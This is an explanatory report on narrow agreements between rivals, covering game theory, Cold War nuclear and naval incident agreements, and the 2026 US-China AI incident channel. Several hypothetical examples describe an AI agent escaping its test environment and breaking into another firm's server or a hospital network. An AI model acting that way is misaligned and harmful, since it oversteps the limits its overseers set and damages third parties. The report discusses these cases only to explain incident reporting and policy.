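# Narrow agreements on AI safety measures between rival developers and states

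## What a narrow agreement is and why rivals can make one

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents, according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an alert system days earlier, in talks that left out the countries' worsening dispute over chip export controls.

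A narrow agreement is an agreement on one safety measure between parties who need not share wider aims or reasons. The parties may be governments that distrust each other, or frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models and compete to sell them. The measure might be a warning after an AI incident, a test of a model by an outside body before its public release, or a common form for describing attacks on models. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, or acts outside the limits set for it in a way that could. The parties can leave everything else in dispute, including how dangerous AI is, and neither has to trust the other in general.

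Constitutional law and game theory help explain why rivals would make a narrow agreement. Constitutional law scholars have studied how people who disagree about reasons still agree about actions. Game theory, which deals with parties who have a motive to cheat, explains why some agreements last. It also gives reason to suspect that the agreements that last most easily change the least.

### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why

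The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people in legal disputes often agree on an outcome, and on a fairly low-level explanation of it, while disagreeing about the underlying principle. When an abstraction divides them, they move to something more particular. For example, two judges can both order a factory to pay for poisoning a river, one because she thinks polluters deserve to pay and the other because he thinks the payment will deter other polluters. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement, and he thought such agreements were a source of social stability and a way for people who differ to show each other respect.

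An incident channel can work the same way. One government may want it because it fears that an AI system will escape human control, while the other may mainly fear that someone will mistake an accident for an attack. They can set up the channel without agreeing on which fear matters more.

Sunstein (2007) added, in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, that people can agree on an abstract formulation, such as freedom of speech, and leave its application open, or agree on a particular practice and leave the abstraction open. A pledge to develop AI responsibly is an agreement on an abstraction. A narrow agreement is always an agreement on a practice, such as a promise to call within a set number of hours of a defined event.

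Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to a division among AI policy scholars. Some worked on near-term harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, others on the long-term dangers of much more capable systems, and policymakers might come to see them all as quarrelling interest groups. Stix and Maas proposed that the two camps back the same policies for different reasons. On publishing research that others could misuse, for example, one camp might worry about criminals and misinformation and the other about the eventual open development of advanced AI, but both could want researchers to take more care. The proposal applies only when there is an urgent practical need and the underlying disagreement looks intractable, either because nobody can resolve it soon or because nobody has time to reason it through.

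Both conditions plausibly hold between rival states and rival companies, perhaps more strongly than they did between the scholars. But the idea applies only partly to such rivals. On Stix and Maas's account, the two camps both wanted to make AI policy responsible and ethical, and neither made money when the other's proposal failed, whereas a company can make money when its competitor's product fails. Sunstein's idea explains how parties can agree without a shared reason, but it explains much less about whether a party will keep its word when it could gain by breaking it.

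Stix and Maas acknowledged that the incompletely theorized agreements they proposed can be brittle. Because the parties skipped the argument over reasons, they may not know what the agreement covers or which future question will break it. Suppose an AI system gets out of its test environment and its developer catches it within the hour. A government that joined because it feared runaway systems will expect a call, but one that joined to prevent mistaken retaliation may see no reason to make one. The two governments will then discover their disagreement during an incident.

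Stix and Maas also described such agreements as stopgaps. Parties who settle on policy X too quickly may cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer policy Y. If the agreement is poorly drafted, they may agree only on a vague principle that commits them to no action. Stix and Maas considered that the worst of both worlds, since it discourages open argument about principles and produces no policy either. They proposed tying every such agreement to concrete actions.

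Defenders of narrow agreements can answer that a conversation about policy Y needs people who already talk to one another, and that a small arrangement builds this working contact. It does so only if the parties use the channel it creates. Stix and Maas's own history gives the defenders' reply some support. In the 1950s and 1960s, a community of scientists opposed to anti-ballistic missile systems largely agreed on concrete policy goals and built links with both policymakers and Soviet scientists. Their work helped create the conditions for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But these were contacts among experts, and they did not grow out of a smaller treaty, so the case is suggestive at best.

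Rivals can at least stay in contact during a dispute over a related issue. In November 2026, days after Washington tightened its chip controls, the American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen. By the Chinese account, they pledged greater cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

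Many narrow agreements concern safety information, and people in the field often use the names for different kinds of exchange interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is an attempt to distinguish these kinds. The Forum is an industry body whose members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have had their own information-sharing agreement since March 2025.

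Suppose a developer discovers that one of its AI agents, a program that carries out tasks on its own, has escaped a test environment and broken into another firm's server. Incident response means shutting the agent down, finding the cause and repairing the damage. Incident reporting means notifying the responsible government body. Information sharing means telling other developers about the flaw in the test environment so they can check their own.

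| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, mostly ahead of any incident | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
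| Basis | Voluntary choice and trust | Usually a legal duty, with a defined trigger | The needs of the moment |

Much of the Frontier Model Forum's advice concerns what happens when designers mix these up. Sharing depends on trust, and it quickly loses value once participants fear that it will lead to a penalty or a lawsuit, or help a competitor. If joining a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report, firms will rationally share less. Other developers can learn from near misses (events that could have become incidents but did no harm), but a legal duty to report every one could overwhelm the authority and hide the serious cases. The Forum would therefore leave lesser events of this kind mainly to voluntary channels. It also warns against deadlines so short that firms could meet them only if they had already finished analysing the cause, and against assuming that an office can act on reports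 because it receives them.

This advice comes from the companies that would have to do the reporting, and they have an interest in keeping legal duties few and precise. (The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory reporting itself.) Their argument still has force, because companies will disclose less if a rule punishes them for candour. But under a voluntary system, a company can keep quiet about an embarrassing near miss, and outsiders may never find out.

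The Forum observes that organisations with tested procedures and existing relationships are better placed to respond than those that build them under pressure. This is probably the most practical argument for working contact.

A channel between governments does not fit neatly into any of the columns. Like reporting, it is triggered by an event, but the message goes to an equal who cannot fine the sender for staying silent. In that respect it resembles sharing between competitors, and it raises the same question of why the sender would disclose anything.

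### When withholding pays

Some safety measures give nobody a reason to cheat. Suppose two developers want to exchange incident reports and each has its own format. If both adopt one format, each can easily compare the other's reports with its own. They may argue about whose format to choose, but once they have chosen, a company that goes back to its old format only makes the exchange less useful to itself. An agreement that solves a coordination problem like this needs no penalty and hardly any checking.

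Deciding what goes into the reports is a collaboration problem, the simplest form of which is the prisoner's dilemma. A developer that learns how its rival's safeguards failed can easily fix its own, but disclosing its own failures may help the rival or alarm customers. Each side therefore does best when the other shares and it withholds. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) call such situations "mixed-motive games" in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*

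Suppose, purely for illustration, that two companies choose in each round, perhaps each quarter, whether to share or withhold. Each gains 3 if both share and 1 if both withhold. If only one shares, it gains 0 and the other gains 5. In a single round, withholding is better whatever the other company does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Both therefore withhold and gain 1 each, when they could have gained 3 each by sharing.

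Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can do better. Suppose each shares until the other withholds, and after that never shares again. Let w be the weight a company puts on the next round compared with the present one, so that at w = 0.9 a gain next quarter counts for nine tenths of the same gain now. The weight is lower if the company is impatient, and also if it doubts that there will be a next round. A company that keeps sharing receives 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). A company that withholds receives 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Sharing is at least as good when

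3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, and therefore

w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The side that cheats gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round. At a weight of 0.5, those later losses add up to exactly 2.

A narrower agreement might cover only descriptions of attacks on the companies' safeguards and leave out how they train their models. A company that withholds while the other shares would then get 3.5, because it has less to gain from the other's information and less reason to hide its own. The threshold drops to (3.5 − 3)/(3.5 − 1) = 0.2, so companies can keep this agreement even if they care rather little about the next round and don't like or trust each other.

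The speed of detection matters as much as the temptation to cheat. If the other side notices a breach only after two rounds, the cheat collects 5 twice before cooperation ends. The condition for the broad agreement then becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4w², so w must be at least about 0.71. A narrower agreement can make up for slow detection. If it lowers the temptation to 3.5, the threshold with the same two-round delay is about 0.45, which is still below what the broad agreement needed when each side spotted a breach at once.

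The example overstates the benefit of narrowing because it keeps the value of mutual sharing at 3 while the content shrinks. In practice, leaving things out would usually make the exchange less useful too. If narrowing cut the value of mutual sharing to 1.5 and the gain from withholding to 2, the threshold would be (2 − 1.5)/(2 − 1) = 0.5, the same as before narrowing. Narrowing helps when someone can distinguish what a competitor could exploit from what makes everyone safer, so that the agreement leaves out the first and keeps the second.

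The calculation also leaves out a good deal:

- There are more than two frontier developers, and they are not equally strong. The leader may lose more by sharing than a laggard does.
- Sharing is rarely all or nothing. A company can share late, or share only the dull half.
- A missing report may mean that nothing happened. A partner who ends cooperation for good over a misunderstanding destroys something valuable.
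- The threat to end cooperation for good is itself doubtful, since after a breach both sides would gain by starting again, and both know it.
- The weight on the future can collapse. A developer convinced that the first company to reach some level of capability will win outright has little reason to care about round ten.
- The numbers cover only what the two companies gain. They contain no entry for members of the public whom an unshared danger might hurt.

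### Depth

Downs and colleagues argued that whether the parties keep an agreement is a poor test of it. They were answering a group of scholars they called the managerial school, who had found that states mostly comply with their international agreements even though hardly anyone enforces them. The managerial scholars attributed the remaining breaches to ambiguous texts, limited administrative capacity and changed circumstances, and seldom to bad faith. They recommended consultation, technical help and openness, and regarded punishment as costly and likely to set off rounds of retaliation.

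Downs and colleagues largely accepted the finding but rejected the inference drawn from it. They imagined a school-board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets have harmed the orchestras in her district. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But orchestras with less time to rehearse may have picked easier pieces. States also choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

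The board member failed to control for the difficulty of the music. The equivalent for a treaty is its depth, which is how much it changes a party's behavior from what it would have been without the treaty. Nobody can observe that baseline, so Downs and colleagues suggested estimating it from conditions at signing or from the trend before signing. They admitted that both estimates are crude.

By that measure, several famous agreements look shallow. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Most of the cuts in emissions covered by the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified it.

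Downs and colleagues applied the logic of the sharing example to tariffs. In their model, two states begin with tariffs of 100 percent, and each values the next period at 0.95 times the current one. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if a breach is punished for two periods. Even if a breach ends cooperation for good, the threat can sustain a cut of at most about 37 percent. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits, so a deeper agreement needs a heavier penalty. This applies only to collaboration problems. A common report format might change every report a company writes without giving it a reason to cheat.

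An agreement can be narrow without being shallow, as the regulation of oil tankers shows. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 the regulators required tankers to have separate ballast tanks. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks cost owners money and reduced cargo space. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and each day of detention cost its operator about $20,000. The requirement covered a single piece of equipment, but it changed how owners built and fitted their ships.

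The treaties at the end of the Cold War that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic arsenals fit the thesis awkwardly, because they were deep on paper but had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet system which would have built those weapons no longer existed, so the treaties may have required less than they seemed to. That's a fair point, but it also shows how hard depth is to pin down, since a critic who may change the counterfactual can call almost any inconvenient treaty shallow. They also conceded that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than all dispute resolution and enforcement combined. Finally, they raised but did not settle the possibility that depth trades off against membership, since a few states that are unlikely to cheat can set demanding terms, while regimes with many members tend towards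 shallow ones.

Downs and colleagues saw nothing wrong with shallow agreements in themselves. Two governments that would both want to talk in an emergency gain a great deal from a hotline set up in advance, even if neither gives up anything to have it. But keeping an easy promise is not evidence that a party would keep a hard one. A developer that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities gives up nothing by pledging to test them, so its perfect compliance doesn't show whether it would delay a release because of a test result while a competitor went ahead.

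## Earlier agreements between military rivals on accidents and incidents at sea

In 1971 and 1972, while they had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other, the United States and the Soviet Union made two narrow agreements. The 1971 agreement covered nuclear accidents, and the 1972 agreement covered encounters between warships and aircraft at sea. Both outlasted the Soviet Union. In 1998 the United States and China signed a maritime agreement that borrowed a good deal from the 1972 one, but it has worked much less well.

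### Nuclear accidents

The 1971 U.S.-Soviet agreement began as a side discussion at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, where both delegations worried that a war could start by accident. They set up two working groups, one on what the governments should tell each other in a nuclear incident and one on improving the hotline, the direct link between Washington and Moscow. According to the history printed with the text in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, the groups had resolved the main issues by the summer, and the governments signed on 30 September.

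The agreement has three triggers, the conditions that oblige a party to notify the other:

- An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. Notice must be immediate, and the side that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless or destroy it.
- A missile warning system picks up objects that nobody can identify, or shows signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. Notice must again be immediate.
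- One side plans a missile launch that will leave its own territory in the other's direction. It must give notice beforehand.

In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side must reduce the chance that the other misinterprets its actions, and may send or request information if it sees fit. Both sides send urgent messages mainly over the hotline.

Only the launch trigger leaves little room for argument. The other two depend on whether an event could create a risk of war, which each government judges for itself, with no inspector to contradict it. But a government that has lost control of a bomb badly wants the other side to know that the explosion was not an attack. Honesty is then in its own interest, so the agreement is close to a pure coordination problem and needs little enforcement. The agreement also requires little in places, since each side promises to improve its own safeguards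 against accidents only "as it deems necessary".

The warning-system trigger is the unusual one because the duty falls on the side that notices something strange, even if that side doesn't know who caused it.

Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists the agreement as still in force in January 2020. Earlier agreements had required notice of only some strategic missile launches, and the two governments expanded this in a further agreement in 1988, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) call such modest and clearly defined notification agreements durable and successful. They also warn that Washington and Moscow now have no arms control agreements with each other for the first time since 1972.

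### Rules for ships and aircraft

During the 1960s, American and Soviet crews regularly steered at each other's ships to force them to turn away, aimed weapons at them and shone searchlights at their bridges. In May 1967, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber making close passes at the carrier USS *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012) treats these events as the groundwork for the 1972 U.S.-Soviet accord. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed talks in March 1968, after the collisions but before the crash. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970.

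The talks took only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this to naval staffs discussing practical matters away from political attention. A coming summit also helped. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the historian David Winkler quotes Herbert Okun, deputy head of the American delegation, who was sure of a deal once President Nixon had accepted an invitation to Moscow, because leaders want agreements to sign at summits. U.S. Navy Secretary John Warner and Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

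Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, sets out its provisions. Most of them concern conduct that a captain or pilot can recognise on the spot:

- Ships keep well clear of each other and do not get in the way of the other side's formations.
- A ship sent to watch the other fleet stays far enough off to avoid a collision, and does not embarrass or endanger the ships it is watching.
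- Crews do not stage mock attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, and do not shine lights on the other side's bridges.
- Ships leave room for vessels that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies.
- Pilots approach with caution, perform no aerobatics over ships and drop nothing dangerous near them.

Ships signal when they are about to launch aircraft, for instance, or when submarines are exercising nearby. They use the international code and special signals that the two navies worked out in the first year. Each side broadcasts a warning three to five days before any action that could endanger ships or aircraft. After a collision, each navy sends information to the other through the naval attaché at the other country's embassy. Delegations from the two navies meet every year to review how the rules are working. The first meeting of the agreement's consultative committee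 led to a 1973 protocol that extended the ban on mock attacks to cover non-military ships.

The agreement does not define "well clear" in metres. The Soviet delegation wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the Americans refused, so the two sides only agreed to have a committee study whether fixed distances would work. A fixed distance would have made breaches easier to prove, but it would also have let either navy push the other's ships away simply by approaching them.

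The agreement also does not limit the size or weapons of either fleet. The Soviet Union was then carrying out a huge shipbuilding programme, and by Pedrozo's count it had twenty-five cruisers to America's nine. The negotiators finished in eighteen days, which would have been unlikely if they had also had to settle the balance between the fleets.

### What happened to the incidents

Incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement, according to Pedrozo, citing retired rear admiral Eric McVadon. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them. An Air University review of Winkler's history of the subject reports that incidents became dramatically less frequent and less severe.

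Bogart (2018), in *Book Review*, finds over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 in the same history, a total that includes the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. That total is hard to reconcile with forty a year, a rate at which the Soviet navy alone would have passed 300 before 1980. Either the yearly number kept falling steeply or the two counts define an incident differently, and probably both.

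It is also hard to say how much of the fall the agreement caused. The talks followed an unusually bad period, so incidents might have declined somewhat anyway. Relations between the two governments were also warming, and new international collision rules came into force in 1977. Technology can also reduce dangerous encounters without an agreement. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII?* (2018) notes that clashes between American and Soviet aircraft fell sharply once American reconnaissance satellites were working.

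The navies' responses to particular complaints are better evidence. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that when a type of Soviet harassment began to look like a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting and it stopped. The Americans also changed how their aircraft joined up on Soviet bombers after the Soviets objected. This account, reported in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), rests on one official's word. But Lehman served in an administration with little wish to flatter Moscow, and the process he described could have produced the fall in incidents.

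The agreement applied only on the high seas, which mattered in February 1988, when two American warships sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The ships were there to contest a Soviet rule that foreign warships needed permission, and Soviet frigates deliberately bumped them both. The two governments then took up the legal question, and in September 1989 the Soviet Union accepted that warships may pass peacefully through territorial waters without asking permission or giving notice.

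### The reviews in bad years

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. The following April, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach and demand a renegotiation. He added that the review was meant for seeking redress for violations, and the Americans now had violations to complain about. He prevailed, and the delegation went to Moscow.

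The Americans showed their displeasure at the invasion of Afghanistan by refusing lavish entertainment outside the capital. Their Soviet hosts were annoyed and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Earlier Soviet delegations to the United States had toured New York, but the 1981 delegation was taken to the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in Virginia. Winkler still describes the talks from 1981 to 1983 as cordial.

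The longest Cold War interruption Winkler records came in 1985, when the American defence secretary moved the May review to November after Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer, was killed in East Germany. Other military contacts had stopped altogether. Winkler gives much of the credit to secrecy. The US Navy marked papers for these meetings as being for American and Soviet eyes only. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s remembered a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promising to punish him. The admiral probably would not have done so in front of journalists.

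### China and the unanswered lines

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It provided for confidential annual meetings like those under the 1972 US-Soviet agreement, but left out that agreement's signals. American negotiators kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because they were associated with the Cold War.

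On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot was lost, and China held the American crew for eleven days. The two sides held a special meeting under their 1998 agreement, but not until September, in Guam. In 2009 two Chinese cargo ships, accompanied by government vessels, tried to snag the cable that the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* was towing and then stopped in front of it. FAS's *Incidents at Sea* describes the 1998 agreement as evidently inadequate to that dispute.

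By 2014 navies around the Pacific had adopted a common signalling code, and that November the United States and China agreed on the missing rules for encounters between ships, including the 1972 ban on mock attacks. They added rules for aircraft in 2015. The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) pointed out that the 2014 arrangement was not legally binding and that either side could drop it. Dangerous encounters continued, so weak drafting in 1998 can't fully explain them.

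The direct telephone line that the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on in 2008 has been no more effective. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China declined. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. In 2001, before the line existed, American officials had struggled for hours to reach anyone senior after the collision. China also cancelled the maritime consultations in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. By contrast, the equivalent meetings between the United States and the Soviet Union had continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

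One explanation is that the two governments want a hotline for different purposes. Washington treats it as a crisis tool, to be used most when relations are worst. Beijing seems to treat military contact as dependent on good relations, and therefore as something to withdraw in protest. The reason Beijing gave in 2023 and its habit of breaking off contacts over Taiwan both fit this explanation well.

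Another explanation for China's refusal to take US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's call is that no agreement required it to answer. Some agreements do set a deadline for replies. Under the Vienna Document, a set of military confidence-building measures among European and North American states, a government asked about unusual troop movements must answer within 48 hours. But the 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow contains no explicit duty to answer either, so the lack of a duty better explains why China could refuse the call without breaking a promise than why it wanted to refuse.

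The third explanation is that China has an incentive to keep encounters dangerous. It objects to American surveillance near its coast, including in its exclusive economic zone, which reaches 200 nautical miles out. Fan Changlong, one of its most senior generals, said the United States should halt it. If the danger of a collision discourages the United States from sending patrols, rules that remove the danger also remove that deterrent. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the Pacific, has said he believes Chinese crews follow orders to create tense situations so that others will leave. He has a stake in the dispute, but if he is right, the close passes are policy, and China would have to give up a way of deterring patrols to comply with a safety agreement.

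This seems the best explanation of the behaviour at sea. It explains the balloon incident much less well, because the balloon was Chinese and had flown over America, so a phone call would not have made any American patrol safer. The view of contact as a favour fits that case better.

Pedrozo, who worked on the 1998 agreement as a Pentagon official, opposed a fuller one. He feared that China would use the talks to win stand-off distances and then force out American patrols. He also argued that the 1972 agreement worked because both superpowers wanted their own warships free to sail almost anywhere. If he is right, the two navies were less divided than their disagreements over communism and Afghanistan suggested. They mostly accepted each other's right to sail where they did, and the worst trouble came off Crimea, where they disagreed about that right.

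### From ships to AI agents

An agreement on AI incidents could easily copy several of these features, and the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September 2026 is an obvious place to try. One feature is a review with a fixed date, which goes ahead unless somebody cancels it, whereas a hotline call depends on somebody choosing to answer. The attendees should be the people who handle incidents, and they should be able to admit mistakes in private. A deadline for replies would also help, though a government that finds silence useful could ignore it.

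It is less clear what the AI equivalent of identifying a ship would be. A warship has a flag, a hull number and a captain. When one cuts across another's bow, the other crew knows at once who did it and can photograph it, so the two navies could discuss conduct at their meetings rather than who was responsible. An AI agent found breaking into a hospital network may be running on rented servers in one country, using a model built in a second, on the instructions of somebody in a third or of nobody. The government that built the original model may not know whether it has anything to report.

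Two older provisions help with this. One is the 1971 duty to give notice of unidentified objects. The other is in the 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities. A side that detected harmful interference with its command networks could tell the other without having to prove anything first, and the other had to stop promptly if it found that its own forces were the cause. A similar rule for AI would let a government report an agent's behavior and require the other government to find out whether the agent is one of its own. However, each warning would reveal something about what the sender can detect, which governments guard closely.

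The Soviet admiral could promise to punish his pilot because the pilot was under his command. Military officers won't have that authority over many AI agents, which will belong to private companies or their customers. Pedrozo found the same problem at sea. Most of the Chinese interference between 2005 and 2009 came from fisheries and oceanographic agencies, and in 2009 cargo ships and trawlers also took part. None of them answered to the navy, so an agreement between navies would not have covered them.

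## The United States and China: human control of weapons and a channel for AI incidents

Since 2024 the American and Chinese presidents have affirmed that humans should keep control of certain military decisions, and their governments have promised to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither commitment is a treaty, and the two governments have jointly written no more than half a page about them.

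### Geneva and Lima

The idea of an emergency line for AI came before the agreement to build one. When Xi Jinping met Joe Biden at Woodside, California, in November 2023, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed such a line, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The leaders authorised talks.

The talks opened in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegation dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls, the American rules on which advanced chips Chinese firms can buy. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability.

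China had some reason to be suspicious of American appeals for caution about advanced AI. The United States was already restricting China's access to chips, so these appeals could easily look like another attempt to hold it back. Mutual restraint also tends to favour whichever side is ahead when it begins.

The two delegations also seem to have come for different purposes. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes an American side under the National Security Council and the State Department, with officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The agencies supporting the Chinese side included the science ministry, the planning commission and the internet regulator. Beijing seemed to treat the talks as one pillar of the wider relationship, much as it had with climate talks. A delegation with that brief would naturally raise chips, the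 most troubling issue in the relationship in 2024.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. It said they also stressed prudence in developing military AI. An official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

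It's hard to tell how much the May 2024 talks in Geneva contributed to a later agreement. An issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the talks with producing it. But Asia Financial reported that the delegations were not believed to have discussed nuclear decisions in Geneva.

The United States and China probably agreed on the Lima statement at least as much because it left out the size of their nuclear arsenals as because of what it included. Washington had spent months trying to overcome China's resistance to nuclear arms talks, and official talks had resumed briefly and then stalled. The Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably field more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States had deployed 1,770. The statement placed no obligations on China concerning the size of its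 arsenal. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea had also left out the size of the two fleets.

The White House's wording of the Lima statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. People sometimes describe the statement more broadly, as the Los Angeles Times does when it calls it an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Command and control also includes the sensors that detect a launch, the software that interprets their signals and the systems that carry orders. Under the White House's wording, a program could read the radar, conclude that missiles are on the way and recommend a strike to a president with a few minutes to decide. If the president said yes, the government would have kept its word because a human made the decision.

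Neither government showed much sign of wanting to let software launch its missiles, so the statement probably changed almost nothing at the time. It could still make such a step more awkward for a later government. Sullivan valued it mainly as a beginning, "a breaking of the seal". He urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they seemed uninterested, and direct contact on AI safety lapsed for about two years.

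### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In spring 2026 the American developer Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model skilled at breaking into computer systems. People in both governments feared it could get into government databases, banks and healthcare systems. On 11 May the Los Angeles Times reported that this shared fear had led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel. A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel but hadn't settled how formal it should be. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, still saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance.

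Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue about AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named upcoming talks on "AI protocols" as one of the visit's three most important achievements.

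The schedule of summits may have mattered as much as Mythos. Trump and Xi planned several meetings in 2026, and an upcoming summit had also helped bring about the 1972 naval agreement. But a summit can produce an agreement on almost anything, and Mythos helps explain why this one produced something on AI. In Geneva, the Americans had asked Chinese officials to worry about AI systems that did not yet exist. By May 2026, an American company had a model that could plausibly break into Chinese networks, a threat Chinese officials could worry about without accepting any theory of runaway AI.

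### Two versions of the September agreement

US and Chinese economic teams worked out the details during trade negotiations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. They agreed that Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, would set up an AI dialogue under the same mechanism, and they held a first session, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi's state visit followed, from 23 to 25 September.

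Each government then published its own list of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints its wording. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. China's State Council, the central government, used the same words on AI as the ministry, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them beside the American ones.

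| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
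| Channel | Both "agreed to establish" one for SI incidents | Both "agree to establish" one for AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

The two versions are so close that officials must have settled most of the wording together. In both, the governments have agreed to set up the channel but give no date for when it will start working.

The dates differ slightly. A session in October would have met the White House's deadline but not the Chinese one. The commerce ministry in Beijing used a third wording, "before the end of November". Some reports treated the November session as the first, but both governments called it the "next" exchange, which fits the ministry's account that a first session took place during the trade talks.

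The two sides disagreed more publicly about what to call AI. Trump told reporters that he prefers "super intelligence" because "artificial" means fake, and he wrote after the talks that Xi had seemed to like the new name. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that Beijing attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The spokesperson was politely declining to adopt the term, and Chinese officials have continued to say "AI".

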